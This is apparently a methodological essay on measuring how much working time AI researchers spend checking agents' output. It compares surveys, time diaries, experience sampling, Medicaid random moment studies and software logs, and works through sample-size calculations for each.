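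Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, this means they thought they had finished in 80 minutes when they had needed 119. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

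The developers' reports on individual tasks were much more accurate. On a subset of the tasks, the slowdown was 24% when calculated from their reported times and 25% when calculated from the length of their screen recordings. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time each task took, so they could roughly tell long tasks from short ones. They misjudged the overall effect of AI, which required comparing the work they had done with work they had only imagined.

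Effort may be part of the explanation. Some developers told Becker and colleagues that working with AI felt easier, and if people judge time partly by effort, easier work will seem to take less time. There is little evidence for this, though, and other developers noticed no difference in effort.

The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since then. But METR based that view partly on conversations with developers, the kind of evidence that misled people in the first trial. Newer tools don't make people better at judging how long their work would have taken without those tools.

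### METR's survey and better questions

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It mainly asked how much more they achieved with AI, but also how they divided their working time. METR checked for signs of careless or confused answers, such as claiming more experience with agents than with AI tools in general. By far the most common problem was shares of working time that added up to well over 100%. METR gave an answer one penalty point if the shares totaled at least 150%, even using the low end of what the person had reported, and a second point if they reached 300%.

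METR removed ten people whose answers had received more than five penalty points. An impossible division of time added only two points, so that error alone excluded nobody. This was reasonable in a survey about productivity, but a survey about working time could keep such answers only by correcting them or asking the respondents again.

The wording of the questions mattered here too. The median respondent said that AI let them work three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, depending on how METR asked. Speed and value can differ because someone might use AI to build a website in one hour that would have taken 30 hours by hand, but that they would never have thought worth building without AI. However, METR had written two of the questions about value so that the answers should roughly match, and those answers still differed noticeably.

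METR recommends that AI companies define exactly what they want to measure, survey enough people, and question managers or staff who study productivity ahead of individual researchers. It would also shorten its own survey, because many participants complained of fatigue, and repeat it with the same people.

The advice about managers suits METR's question, since managers can compare the output of a whole team. It works much less well for measuring checking, because a manager may know that an engineer approved a change, but only the engineer knows whether she read all of it.

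The sequence of questions that worked for weekly hours is a better model for asking about time spent checking agents' output. A survey could first ask how many hours a researcher worked last week, how long she spent checking on an ordinary day, and whether any day was very different, then ask for her total checking time that week. The form could also show a running total of the time she reports for all activities, so that she sees when it exceeds the hours she worked. This would prevent impossible totals, but she could still divide a plausible total wrongly among her activities.

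### Does a constant bias cancel out?

A company could accept all this and still defend a yearly survey of its staff, since the trend will be right if researchers always overstate checking by the same amount. The arithmetic is simple:

change in the reported share = change in the true share + change in the bias

The defence works only if the last term is zero. Suppose checking rises from 10% to 14% of working time while the bias grows from 2 points to 8. The survey will show a rise from 12% to 22%, but 6 of those 10 points come from the growing bias in people's answers.

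The overall figures from Beller and colleagues suggest that people overstate the time they spend testing by a factor of 1.75. If people overstate checking by the same constant factor, a fall from 20% to 10% will appear in a survey as a fall from 35% to 17.5%. The survey will correctly show that checking halved, but it will show a drop of 17.5 percentage points instead of 10.

Past surveys of working hours give some reason to doubt that bias stays constant. According to Robinson and colleagues, the gap between estimates and diaries in the United States was 1.3 hours a week in 1965, 3.6 in 1975 and 6.2 in 1985, before falling to 2.7 in the mid-1990s. Relying on estimates alone would have added nearly five hours to the change in the working week between 1965 and 1985. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the gaps come from different surveys and Frazis and Stewart found mistakes in the later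 data. Still, Robinson and colleagues offer a plausible cause. As more people moved into jobs with irregular schedules and no time clock, they had fewer fixed points from which to work out their hours.

People's answers can change just because they are asked again. Frazis and Stewart report that people in their first interview for the employment survey said they worked 1.1 hours more per week, on average, than people in their eighth. Measuring the same researchers twice reduces random error, but practice may also slightly lower the hours they report. Adding some new participants in the second round would help show how large this effect is.

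### How agents could change the bias

Agents seem likely to change the bias in people's estimates of how much time they spend checking. A programmer who writes code all morning and tests it after lunch has some landmarks to remember the day by. Someone who moves between four agents has far fewer, and she checks in short episodes that are easy to forget, which would tend to lower her estimate.

Other changes would raise researchers' estimates of the time they spend supervising agents. Jacobs suggests that people may mistake more intense work for longer work, and reading unfamiliar code for faults is tiring. A researcher with agents running in the background may count an hour of writing as an hour of supervision as well. And if her employer starts telling regulators how carefully its staff check AI-generated code, she will have more reason to give a high estimate.

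The bias could also shrink as people learn about it. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and lowered their answers, bringing them closer to the truth, but they may also have overcorrected or do different work. If a company showed its researchers how much they had overstated their checking time last year, this year's answers might be more accurate, and the survey would then show a fall in checking time that hadn't happened.

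An upward drift looks more likely than a downward one while checking is prominent and its value is in the news, but the evidence is inconclusive. None of these studies measured the error in people's estimates of the time they spend checking agents' work even once, let alone at two dates. Without such a measurement, a five-point rise or fall in the survey figure for checking is very weak evidence of which way the true figure moved.

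### What estimates are still good for

Self-reports can reveal very large changes despite errors of this size. If researchers said that writing code by hand had fallen from 60% of their time to 5%, the bias in their estimates would have to shift by 55 points to produce that result without any real change. Even the difference between Eclipse and Android Studio users in the WatchDog study was only about 40 points.

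People are also fairly good at reporting how long a single task took if they do so soon after finishing it, as the developers in METR's trial did. A researcher who has just approved an agent's code can probably say whether she spent five minutes or fifty on it. Collecting many such reports takes more work than sending one survey a year, but researchers don't have to remember how they spent a whole month.

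Surveys are most useful for learning things that time records don't capture. METR values them because they are cheap, easy to run inside AI companies, and the only way to answer some questions. A researcher can explain that she skipped a review because a deadline was close, or because the last twenty had found nothing. She can also name kinds of work that a study's categories have missed. Her belief that she spends 30% of her week checking is also worth recording, even if the true share is 20%, because it may lead her to turn down a request to check more.

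## What do time diaries add?

A researcher who keeps a time diary writes down each activity and when it started and stopped. Each entry starts where the last one ended, and she continues until she finishes for the day. An analyst, rather than the researcher, then assigns each entry to a category, adds up the minutes in each category and divides by the length of the day.

A researcher filling in a time diary goes through her day in order, which helps her remember it. If she had coffee at 10:15, opened an agent's code, and then went into a meeting at 11:00, she can't have spent more than 45 minutes on the code. She also doesn't have to estimate what she usually does, so a bad Tuesday counts as only one day and doesn't affect her entry for Wednesday.

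The fixed total also rules out answers that add up to more than 100%, like those in METR's survey. A researcher can still overstate her checking by an hour, but she has to take that hour from her coding or meetings and record when it happened. Forgotten activities are harder to deal with because people usually stretch the entries on either side to cover the time, leaving no gap. A full-day diary always totals 24 hours, but someone who records only her working day can lengthen it by writing 18:00 when she left at 17:00.

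### During the day or afterwards

People can make each diary entry as soon as they finish an activity. In *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023), 51 developers at a large technology company kept diaries this way. They averaged 18 entries a day, about 25 minutes apart, which adds up to seven and a half hours. People forget little in 25 minutes, but stopping to write 18 times a day is a burden when they are trying to concentrate.

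Respondents need only one session to recall the whole of the previous day, as in the American Time Use Survey. But by then a night has passed, and a two-minute look at an agent's output is probably among the first things they forget.

The Day Reconstruction Method is a more structured way of recalling the previous day. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004), in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, designed it to get some of the benefits of experience sampling without interrupting anyone. *As cold as a fish?*, a personality study that used the method, explains that participants first divide the previous day into episodes, such as commuting or writing a report, and describe them in a diary that they know they won't have to show anyone. They then answer questions about each episode, including when it began and ended, what they were doing and how they felt. Listing all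 the episodes first keeps them from dwelling on the most memorable parts of the day.

The method would suit AI researchers quite well. A researcher could first list "filter code, 10:20 to 10:45" in her private notes. In the questionnaire, she would then record which phase of research the episode belonged to, whether she was directing, checking or correcting, and how many agents were running. She would not have to keep these categories in mind while remembering the morning.

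Kahneman and colleagues tested the method on 909 employed women, and the results closely matched established findings from experience sampling. This is some evidence that the method captures the general pattern of people's days. It is weaker evidence that the method accurately measures the length of any one episode, because the study did not check the women's reports against a record of what they had done the day before.

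### The Bell Laboratories study

Programmers have kept diaries while an observer watched them work. *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement* (Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta, 1994) reports on a study of developers at AT&T Bell Laboratories who built telephone switching software. About 3,000 developers worked on the system, which had more than 10 million lines of code.

Bradac, Perry and Votta began with a pilot, described in *Prototyping A Process Monitoring Experiment*, that used data reconstructed from one programmer's personal log. The pilot showed that their categories were poor. Rainer (1999), in *An empirical investigation of software project schedule behaviour*, reproduces the figures: 39% of the time went to work on the project and 61% to waiting, but two thirds of the waiting was "waiting on other". Bradac and colleagues had no other category for time when the programmer was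 simply not working on that project, so they added training, holidays, weekends and reassignment to other work. In the main study, reassignment took more time than any other state, so with the original categories a great deal of other work would have been counted as waiting.

For the main study, 13 developers from four departments filled in a diary every day for a year. They used a flowchart on the form to choose a short code for each one-hour block. If the time had gone to the project that the study was tracking, the code gave the phase of development and the activity. If not, it gave the reason, such as a higher-priority assignment or a wait for some resource. Perry and colleagues revised the form several times after complaints, which cut the time needed to fill it in from 5–10 minutes a day to 2–3.

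The diaries showed that developers worked on the tracked project only 40% of the time and spent about half of those hours on tasks other than coding. They also recorded how often people moved between projects when they got stuck, which no one-off survey would have captured.

To test the diaries, a researcher observed five of the 13 developers who had kept them, chosen at random, and two who had not. She watched each developer for five full days over 12 weeks. The developers picked two of the days, and the other three were chosen at random, without warning. *Understanding Software Development*, a longer account by Perry and colleagues, puts the total observation time at 315 to 350 hours. The researcher recorded events down to about three minutes, and when someone was typing, she asked at regular intervals what they were doing. The team then condensed her notes into larger blocks to compare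 them with the diaries.

They published one of these comparisons. The developer's diary had a single entry for the day: high-level design, from 8:00 to 18:00. The observer had thirteen entries, which ended at 17:05. Grouped by activity, they come to this:

| What the observer recorded | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Trying out code with a colleague, in three sessions | 163 |
| Analyzing the design and writing it up | 121 |
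| Finding a paper and reading it | 86 |
| Administration | 64 |
| Lunch and a break | 59 |
| Answering two questions | 35 |
| Reading the results of a company survey | 17 |

Perry and colleagues counted about five of these hours as high-level design, half of what the diary claimed. They call the sheet typical.

The form allowed a different code for every hour, including lunch, but the developer used one code for ten hours. Long entries were common across the study, with more than 600 lasting between four and five hours. Shorter blocks on the form would not have helped much if people filled a whole morning with the same code.

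Perry and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the diaries were adequate for their intended level of detail. Neither the article nor the longer account gives a figure for overall agreement, such as the percentage of hours on which diary and observer matched, so the average size and direction of the errors are unknown. Their conclusion is reasonable for the question they were asking. An entry such as "high-level design" is enough to show a manager which phase of a project a developer worked on that day, but not how long he spent checking someone's work.

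Most of what the diaries left out was short and unplanned. The observer found that developers spent about 75 minutes a day on unplanned contact with other people, including requests for informal code review, and that 68% of these contacts lasted less than five minutes. The 75 minutes are around 13% of a nine- or ten-hour day, about as much time as a researcher might plausibly spend checking agents.

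The study is more than thirty years old and covers a handful of people in one organisation. In 1999, Rainer knew of no independent study that had tried to corroborate its findings or those of the related studies, which all came from the same company. The study is still valuable because it put an observer next to the people filling in the form.

### How much checking an hourly diary loses

Suppose a researcher spends a four-hour morning drafting a paper and stops six times to check an agent's work, for four minutes each time. Checking takes 24 minutes, or 10% of the morning. If she labels each hour with its main activity, her diary contains four hours of writing and no checking. Even if all six checks fell in the same hour, writing would still fill most of it.

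If each block takes the label of whatever filled most of it, and only checking and one other activity compete for the label, a single check shorter than half a block never appears in the diary. Longer checks are recorded at the right length on average, provided they start at random times. For example, a 40-minute check fills most of a one-hour block two times in three. The diary shows 60 minutes in those cases and none in the others, so the average is 2/3 × 60 = 40 minutes.

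An hourly diary therefore misses every isolated check shorter than 30 minutes, and a diary in 15-minute blocks misses those shorter than seven and a half. Catching four-minute checks would require blocks shorter than eight minutes. An eight-hour day has 96 five-minute blocks, and few people would fill those in honestly for long.

The amount of checking time an hourly diary misses depends on how people organize their checking, which agents are likely to alter. A loss that varies this way does more harm to a study of change than a constant one. Suppose a researcher spends an hour every afternoon in March reading one large piece of agent-written code. By September she runs several agents and does fifteen four-minute checks spread over the day. She still spends an hour a day checking, but an hourly diary shows a fall from 60 minutes to zero, and a reader would conclude that other work had crowded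 out her checking.

Recording actual start and end times instead of time blocks is still imprecise, because people round. Perry and colleagues noticed that their developers generally rounded to the nearest half hour. Shape of Code's *When task time measurements are not reported by developers* (2025) looked at software records of 144 professional developers, covering an estimated 27,000 tasks. It found no tendency for tasks to begin at round times, so the round numbers in people's reports come from the reporting.

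A better solution is to ask about short checks separately, as the American Time Use Survey does with childcare once the diary is finished. After entering "writing, 9:00 to 11:00", the researcher would say how many times she had stopped to check an agent and roughly how long each check took. If she remembers five checks of four minutes, the analyst moves 20 minutes from writing to checking, and the day's total stays the same. She is estimating from memory, so her answer will contain errors, but she only has to think back over two hours.

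### Official figures on researchers' time

Governments already collect much coarser figures on how researchers spend their time. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015) sets out how national statisticians should count the people who do research and development, mainly in full-time equivalents. A person's full-time equivalent is the hours they spend on research and development in a year divided by the hours normally worked in a full-time job, up to a maximum of one. University staff also teach, so statisticians need to know what share of their time goes to research. They may ask academics to estimate it for the year, have them keep diaries for selected weeks, or rely on estimates from heads of department.

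UK universities collect similar figures to work out what their activities cost, under the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC). Academics report what percentage of their time went to teaching, research, other activities and support work such as administration. Some universities use diaries for sample weeks, but academics usually look back over several months and estimate the percentages.

The percentages in a TRAC return can be inaccurate even though they have to total 100%. A head of department reviewing the returns would notice if a lecturer claimed to do no teaching, but could hardly tell whether research took 35% or 45% of the lecturer's time. Users of the data largely have to trust the answers, because neither system routinely checks them against observation.

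The two systems can also give different figures for the same person. If an academic works 60 hours a week and spends 18 of them on research, her research share is 30%. The same 18 hours are 0.45 of a full-time equivalent if a standard week is 40 hours. A company that published time shares for its AI researchers would need to say whether it had divided by hours worked or by a standard week, especially if agents led people to work longer days.

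Neither system could show a shift towards supervision, because both would count writing code and checking an agent's code simply as research.

### Tired participants and missing days

Many people won't keep a diary. In *Identifying Factors Contributing to Bad Days for Software Developers* (2024), 79 of 214 survey respondents joined a diary study that required one short questionnaire each working day. In *Mind the Gap*, Beller, Orgovan and colleagues (2020) asked for even less, a daily report on how productive the day had been, but only 81 of 1,066 developers took part. Over five weeks, they sent in 1,479 of a possible 2,050 reports, or 72%.

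Missing reports matter most if people skip the days that differ from the rest. Suppose a researcher keeps a diary on 18 of 25 working days, which is also 72%. On those days she spends an hour checking agents' work. On the other seven she is rushing to meet a deadline, checks for ten minutes and doesn't fill in the diary. Her true average is 46 minutes a day, but the diary average is 60. The error hides crowding out because the days with the least checking are missing.

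The organisers can reduce this error by asking about a missed day the next morning and recording which days stayed blank. Asking for fewer days also helps. The organisers should choose those days at random, because people who pick their own tend to pick quiet ones, and spread them across the week and the release cycle.

How many days a study needs depends on how much people's days vary. Take 25 researchers who keep diaries in March and again in September, and suppose the share of time each one spends on checking has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points from day to day. If everyone's true share changes by the same amount, the standard error of the measured change with k days per person in each round is

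√2 × 15 / √(25 × k)

With one day each, that is 4.2 points, nearly as large as the five-point fall the study is trying to detect. With nine days it is 1.4 points, which is small enough for the study to detect the fall reliably. Nine days in each round comes to 450 diary days. At three minutes a day, as at Bell Laboratories, that would take about 22 hours of the researchers' time. A more detailed diary that took 15 minutes a day would take 112 hours, still less than five hours per person.

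### Diaries filled in from software logs

Software could fill in part of the diary from records that many companies already have. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs* (Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues) describes a system at Google that combines logs from dozens of tools, including those for email and scheduling meetings. At the end of the day, a researcher could open a draft that already lists her meetings and agent sessions, and correct any errors.

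Such a draft would probably make diaries less tiring and remind people of short checks they would otherwise forget. It could also anchor their answers to its own errors. If the draft lists "checking agent's code, 10:00 to 10:40" because a window was open, but a researcher spent 25 of those minutes on the phone, she has to notice the error and bother to fix it. At the end of a long day, accepting the draft is easier. If she does, the diary repeats the software's mistake with her apparent approval. An analyst who later compared the diary with the logs would find excellent agreement, but this would be little evidence that the diary was accurate.

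The danger is smaller if the draft contains only landmarks, such as an agent finishing at 10:05 and a meeting starting at 11:00, and the researcher fills in what she did in between. Alternatively, she could write her own version before seeing the records and then revise it, with both versions kept so that analysts can see what she changed.

A simple study could test whether pre-filling does more good than harm by giving participants a pre-filled form on a random half of their days and a blank one on the rest, with an observer present on some days of each kind. To see whether participants correct the drafted times or anchor on them, the study could also shift a few of those times by 20 minutes, with participants' consent in advance, and count how many of the errors they fix.

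## How does experience sampling work, and how many prompts does it need?

An hourly diary is too coarse to record a four-minute check, but a random prompt can arrive during one. The researcher who interrupted her writing for six short checks spent 10% of the morning on them, so a prompt at a random minute had a 10% chance of arriving during a check. The chance would have been the same if she had done all her checking at once. One prompt reveals very little about her morning, but over hundreds of prompts, the share that arrive while she is checking gets close to the share of her time she spends on it. She never has to remember a check or judge how long it took.

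This works only if every working minute has the same chance of getting a prompt. If researchers often look over their agents' work after dinner, prompts sent only between nine and five will miss it. A prompt sent whenever an agent finishes would often arrive just as the researcher starts to check the result, so the study would overstate checking. People do answer prompts tied to events more readily. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 Europeans were more likely to answer a survey triggered by a spell of sitting or walking than one sent at a random time.

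Prompts should also be impossible to predict. Two enthusiasts, dreeves and Soule (2011), describe in *TagTime* a program they had used on themselves for nearly four years. Every 45 minutes on average, it asks what they are doing. It picks each gap from an exponential distribution, so the time since the last prompt gives no clue to when the next will come. They point out that someone paid for each prompt that arrived during work would earn the same, on average, as someone paid by the hour. Similarly, a researcher who wanted to look careful could raise her score only by checking more or by lying.

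### From factories to engineers' phones

Factory managers were the first to use the idea, which they called work sampling. An observer notes at random times whether each worker is setting up a machine, assembling parts or standing idle, and the managers use the share of observations in each activity to set a standard time for each job.

In experience sampling, participants do the recording themselves by answering short questionnaires when a signal sounds. They can report feelings and thoughts as well as actions. *Never miss a beep* (Reiter and Schoedel, 2023) credits the psychologists Larson and Csikszentmihalyi with introducing the method, which they described in 1983.

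The psychologist Mark Robinson (2005), in *The Development and Piloting of a Novel Methodology*, used the method to study designers at the engine maker Rolls-Royce. Each designer carried a handheld computer that sounded or vibrated at a random point in every hour, and then entered what they were doing. Robinson chose this over using observers because people behave differently when watched and because observers can't see what a designer is thinking. He built the list of activities from 27 interviews, company documents and a day spent following each of two designers, and revised it several times with senior staff.

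*A Novel Approach to Measuring the Time-Impact of Oversight Activities*, a later study by Marquart and Szajnfarber, is closer to the question of checking. It examined how much time engineers at an American defence contractor spent satisfying the government's monitoring of its contracts. Estimates of the cost of this monitoring ranged from a few per cent of a rocket's price to several times the price. Sixteen staff first kept diaries in 15-minute steps, which supplied the categories. From May to October 2015, about 450 engineers then received prompts by email and text message, and about 50 of them dropped out.

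In the preliminary results, technical work took 49% of the time on government projects, responding to requests for information took 10%, and quality assurance, inspection and safety work took 1%. Engineers will put up with prompts for months, at least when each asks only a question or two.

Researchers have also sent prompts to software developers to study well-being and productivity. *Using Experience Sampling to link Software Repositories with Emotions and Work Well-Being* (2018) and *Individual Differences Limit Predicting Well-being and Productivity Using Software Repositories* (2021) combined developers' answers with records of their work on code. These studies are evidence that the two kinds of data can be used together, but not of how developers divide their time.

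### Random moments in American schools

The US government pays out large sums on the basis of random prompts. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, covers only some of the work that school nurses, therapists and other staff do. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is the federal agency in charge of the program. According to its *What is a Random Moment Time Study?* (2024), federal rules allow schools to use random moments as a "substitute system" for documenting how staff spend their time.

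Every quarter, school districts send a contractor a list of participating staff. The contractor draws random working moments and matches each one to a random person on the list, who describes what they were doing at that moment. The contractor codes the answers and calculates what percentage of staff time went to work that Medicaid covers. That percentage helps determine how much of the salary bill the state can claim.

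The rules are in CMS's *Delivering Services in School-Based Settings* (2023). The sample has to cover the whole school year and follow each employee's own schedule. CMS used to require a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence for direct medical services and 5 points for administrative work, but it now accepts 5 points for both. The sample size comes from this formula:

n = p(1 − p) / (d/z)²

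Here p is the expected share of time, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. CMS sets p at 50%, which gives the largest required sample. A 5-point margin then requires 385 moments, while the old 2-point margin would require 2,401.

Federal auditors have criticized how states carry out random moment sampling. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Exist in State Agencies' Use of Random Moment Sampling* (2018) summarizes audits of ten states that had allocated about $1.3 billion to Medicaid. The auditors objected to $435 million of it, mostly for reasons other than the time studies, such as paperwork that states had not submitted. But all ten states had also broken the rules for the time studies.

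Some Mississippi employees submitted answers for moments that fell on Thanksgiving and Christmas. Missouri ignored the moments that nobody answered. Six states could not supply the "seed", the number needed to regenerate a random sample, so the auditors couldn't confirm that the moments were random. The Office of Inspector General concluded that the method was not an effective way to allocate these costs. *New Jersey's Medicaid School-Based Cost Settlement Process* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) also found that New Jersey's sampling still fell short of federal requirements.

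So Medicaid regulators have relied on random moments, and auditors have caught people using them badly. An AI company could avoid most of these faults with little effort by giving the random seed to an outsider before the study starts, keeping unanswered prompts in the data, and comparing some answers with calendars and agent logs. It should not copy Medicaid's timing. CMS encourages states to give no notice of a moment but allows up to two days, and then allows two working days to reply. A researcher with two days' notice could choose what to be doing at that moment, and one who replies two days late has to rely on memory.

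### How many answers a study needs

Suppose a company expects that its researchers spend about 20% of their time checking, and wants to know the figure to within 2 points. The same formula gives

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.02/1.96)² ≈ 1,540 answers

To detect a change, it needs enough answers in both periods. Suppose the true share falls from 20% in March to 15% in September, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. The number of answers in each period is

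(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

Both results assume that the answers are independent, as they nearly are when each comes from a different person. Thirty answers from one researcher are not independent, because some people check a great deal and others hardly at all. The design effect measures how much this inflates the sample:

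design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If each person gives 30 answers and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The company would then need about 3,500 answers (900 × 3.9) in each period, from about 118 people.

A correlation of 0.1 means that people's true shares have a standard deviation of about 12 points, which seems plausible but is an assumption. The study would need 74 people if the correlation were 0.05 and about 205 if it were 0.2. A pilot with a few dozen researchers would give a rough estimate of the correlation.

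Rolls-Royce wanted to measure activities that take as little as 15 minutes of a designer's eight-hour day, to within 10% (1.5 minutes) either way. Mark Robinson calculated that this required 11,909 answers, which 100 designers could supply in three weeks at eight prompts a day. His calculation treats all the answers as independent. If answers from the same designer had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 12.9, and the margin of error for Rolls-Royce designers in general would be over 5 minutes instead of 1.5.

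A very large company could avoid the problem by prompting each person only once, much as Medicaid does. About 1,150 prompts would produce 900 answers if people answered 78% of them, and no researcher would spend more than a minute or two answering.

### Following the same people

Smaller companies can save most of the extra answers by prompting the same people in both periods, so that lasting differences between them cancel out. The number of people needed is then

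(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2w/m + s²) / 0.05²

Here w is the variance of a single answer around that person's average, and s is the standard deviation of people's true changes. In this example the total variance of an answer is about 0.144, and 90% of it comes from variation within people, so w is about 0.129.

| Design, with 30 answers per person in each period | People needed |
|---|---|
| Different people in March and September | 118 |
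| Same people, whose changes vary with a standard deviation of 8 points | 48 |
| Same people, who all change by the same amount | 28 |

The shift in working time will probably vary between researchers, because one who starts running six agents will see a larger shift than one who runs none.

A research team of 40 is therefore slightly too small for a study of AI researchers in general, because it would have about a 73% chance of detecting the five-point fall. Doubling the answers to 60 per person would raise that chance to 86%.

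The estimate is more precise if the question is only about those 40 people and all of them take part. Differences between them then don't add error, because they are not a sample of a larger group. With 30 answers each, the standard error of the team's average change is about 1.5 points, and the chance of detecting the fall is about 93%. A laboratory's safety staff would probably ask this narrower question first.

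The study should spread its prompts across the release cycle, as it would diary days. This also bothers participants less, because thirty answers over three months is only two or three a week.

The same 30 answers give only a rough estimate of how any one person spends her time. If a researcher reports checking in six of them, her estimated share of time spent checking is 20%, plus or minus 14 points. Managers who wanted to rank their staff would learn almost nothing from this, which may make the staff more willing to answer honestly.

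### Skipped prompts

People typically miss about a fifth of prompts. Perski et al. (2022) pooled studies of health behaviour and found that participants answered 81%. In Reiter and Schoedel's study, 592 German adults answered 78% of 26,750 prompts, although the phone delivered a prompt only when the person was already using it. The 626 Europeans who received more than 11 surveys a day answered only 63%.

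People tire of long studies and answer fewer of the prompts. In *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* (Howard and Lamb, 2023), students' response rate fell from 89% to 70%. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021), which compared 488 earlier studies, also found lower response rates in studies with more prompts or more days. Few of these participants were answering about their jobs, so the figures are only a rough guide for AI researchers. At a 78% response rate, getting 30 answers takes about 39 prompts.

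Like missed diary days, unanswered prompts can bias the results if the missing moments differ from the rest, and a researcher is probably more likely to ignore her phone when she is concentrating. Suppose she spends 20% of her time checking agents' work, and answers 60% of the prompts that arrive while she is checking but 80% of the others. She will then be checking at 0.12/(0.12 + 0.64), or 16%, of the prompts she answers. If she answered prompts at the same rate during all activities in March, but answers fewer while checking in September because agents' work has become harder to follow, the study will report a four-point fall even though she spends as much time checking as before.

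Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021), in *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*, had 228 students wear audio recorders for a week and compared what the students were doing when they answered prompts with what they were doing when they missed them. Almost none of the 46 features coded from the recordings predicted a missed prompt.

Reiter and Schoedel could predict missed prompts moderately well from more than 400 variables, but mainly because people who had missed earlier prompts kept missing them. People were slightly more likely to answer at home or at work, and less likely to answer on a train. The analyst can easily handle habitual non-responders by calculating each person's share first and then averaging the shares, so that people who answer more prompts don't count for more.

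These results are only mildly reassuring, because neither study measured whether people were in the middle of difficult coding when prompted. Teenagers in *In the moment, out of reach?* missed late-morning prompts mostly because of school and evening prompts often because of work, and meetings may well make researchers miss prompts too.

A study can recover many of these moments. The calendar often shows that someone was in a meeting. A researcher who is concentrating could answer up to half an hour late, as long as she describes what she was doing when the prompt arrived. The next morning, she could fill in a short form about any prompts she missed, as in the teenagers' study. Agent logs can also show whether she had an agent's output open more often during missed prompts than during answered ones.

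For the prompts that still go unanswered, the analyst can calculate the lowest and highest possible results. If people answer 78% of prompts and are checking at 20% of those, the true share is 16% if they were never checking when they missed a prompt, and 38% if they always were. CMS applies the lower limit if fewer than 85% of moments get a valid answer. The state must then count every missing one as work that Medicaid doesn't cover, which gives it a financial reason to chase replies. A rule that counted missed prompts as time not spent checking would give AI companies a similar reason to chase replies.

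### Interruptions and reminders

Researchers avoid experience sampling partly because the prompts annoy people. *Beyond Experience Sampling* (Karapanos, 2012) cites a review of human–computer interaction studies in which six papers gave disruption of the activity as the reason for not using the method. The creators of TagTime say that prompts don't break their concentration because the question is about what they are already doing, but they designed the tool and are not typical users.

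Answering prompts takes little time. With the prompting software in *Looking into the Black Box of Employment*, most people who were used to it took less than 90 seconds per prompt. At 90 seconds each, 30 answers take 45 minutes. Matching the precision of 25 people keeping diaries for nine days would take about 53 answers per person, or 80 minutes, compared with two and a quarter hours for nine days of a detailed diary. The main drawback is that prompts break people's concentration, and nobody has measured this effect for people supervising agents.

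A prompt may also remind a researcher that she has an agent to check. Similarly, prompts sometimes brought TagTime's creators back to work when their minds had wandered. The answer to that prompt is still accurate, since it describes what she was doing before the reminder, but her later behaviour may change. If three prompts a day each lead to an extra five-minute check, checking rises by 15 minutes, or 3% of an eight-hour day. That is more than half of the five-point fall in the example. The increase cancels out if the reminders have the same effect in both periods, but the effect may wear off as people get used to them.

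In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues randomly assigned 151 students to three, six or nine questionnaires a day for two weeks. Changes in behaviour were rare, both in the data and in interviews afterwards. However, the students got faster at answering and their ratings varied less over time, so the first few days of a study may not be comparable with the rest. The questionnaires were also about feelings, and prompts may affect behaviour more in a study of working time, where they could remind researchers to check their agents.

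A company could test whether prompts cause researchers to check their agents. Its software would pick twice as many random moments as it needs and send a prompt at only half of them, chosen at random. If researchers open agents' output more often in the half hour after a prompt than in the half hour after a moment without one, the prompts are causing checks. Asking "What were you doing?" should cause fewer checks than asking "Were you checking an agent?"

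### Thoughts and short episodes

A researcher with an agent's progress messages on her screen may be checking them for faults, planning the next experiment or thinking about dinner. She will have forgotten which by the evening, but she can report it at the time if prompted. Daydreams are especially hard to catch any other way because, as dreeves and Soule observe, someone who notices a daydream in time to record its start isn't really daydreaming.

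For AI researchers, each prompt could ask for the main activity, the phase of research, how many agents were running, and what the person was thinking about. A team of 40 that gives 30 answers each will produce 1,200 answers. If waiting takes 10% of the time, about 120 of them will describe waiting. That is enough to estimate the share of waiting time people spend thinking about the agent's work to within about 9 percentage points, or somewhat more once the design effect is included. The prompt could also ask how hard the person was concentrating, which would partly address the lack of a measure of mental effort that Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their time metric.

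People have to report what they were doing at the exact moment of the prompt, even if the answer seems odd. A researcher prompted during a 20-second look at the football scores will be tempted to put "writing code" because she had been doing that all morning. If everyone does this, short activities vanish from the results, including quick checks of an agent.

Prompts are much worse at measuring how long each check lasts. Asking "How long have you been doing this?" doesn't solve the problem, because a random prompt is more likely to arrive during a long check than a short one. If half of a researcher's checks take 2 minutes and half take 20, the average check takes 11 minutes, but ten out of every eleven prompts that arrive while she is checking will arrive during a 20-minute check. The checks sampled this way average about 18 minutes, and reporting that figure would make her checking look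 more thorough than it is.

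## What can software records show, and what do they miss?

Random prompts can show how much of the day a researcher spends checking agents' work, but not how long her checks usually last. Software can record when she opened an agent's code and when she moved on to something else. It runs all day without interrupting her, and it captures two-minute checks she would forget by evening. But the records consist of clicks, keystrokes and window titles, and someone has to infer what she was doing from them.

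Types of telemetry differ in how much they capture. A tool log lists what a person did in one program, while active-window tracking records which program is in front. An agent session log contains everything the person and the agent wrote to each other. A screen recording captures the whole display.

### How Google turns tool logs into hours

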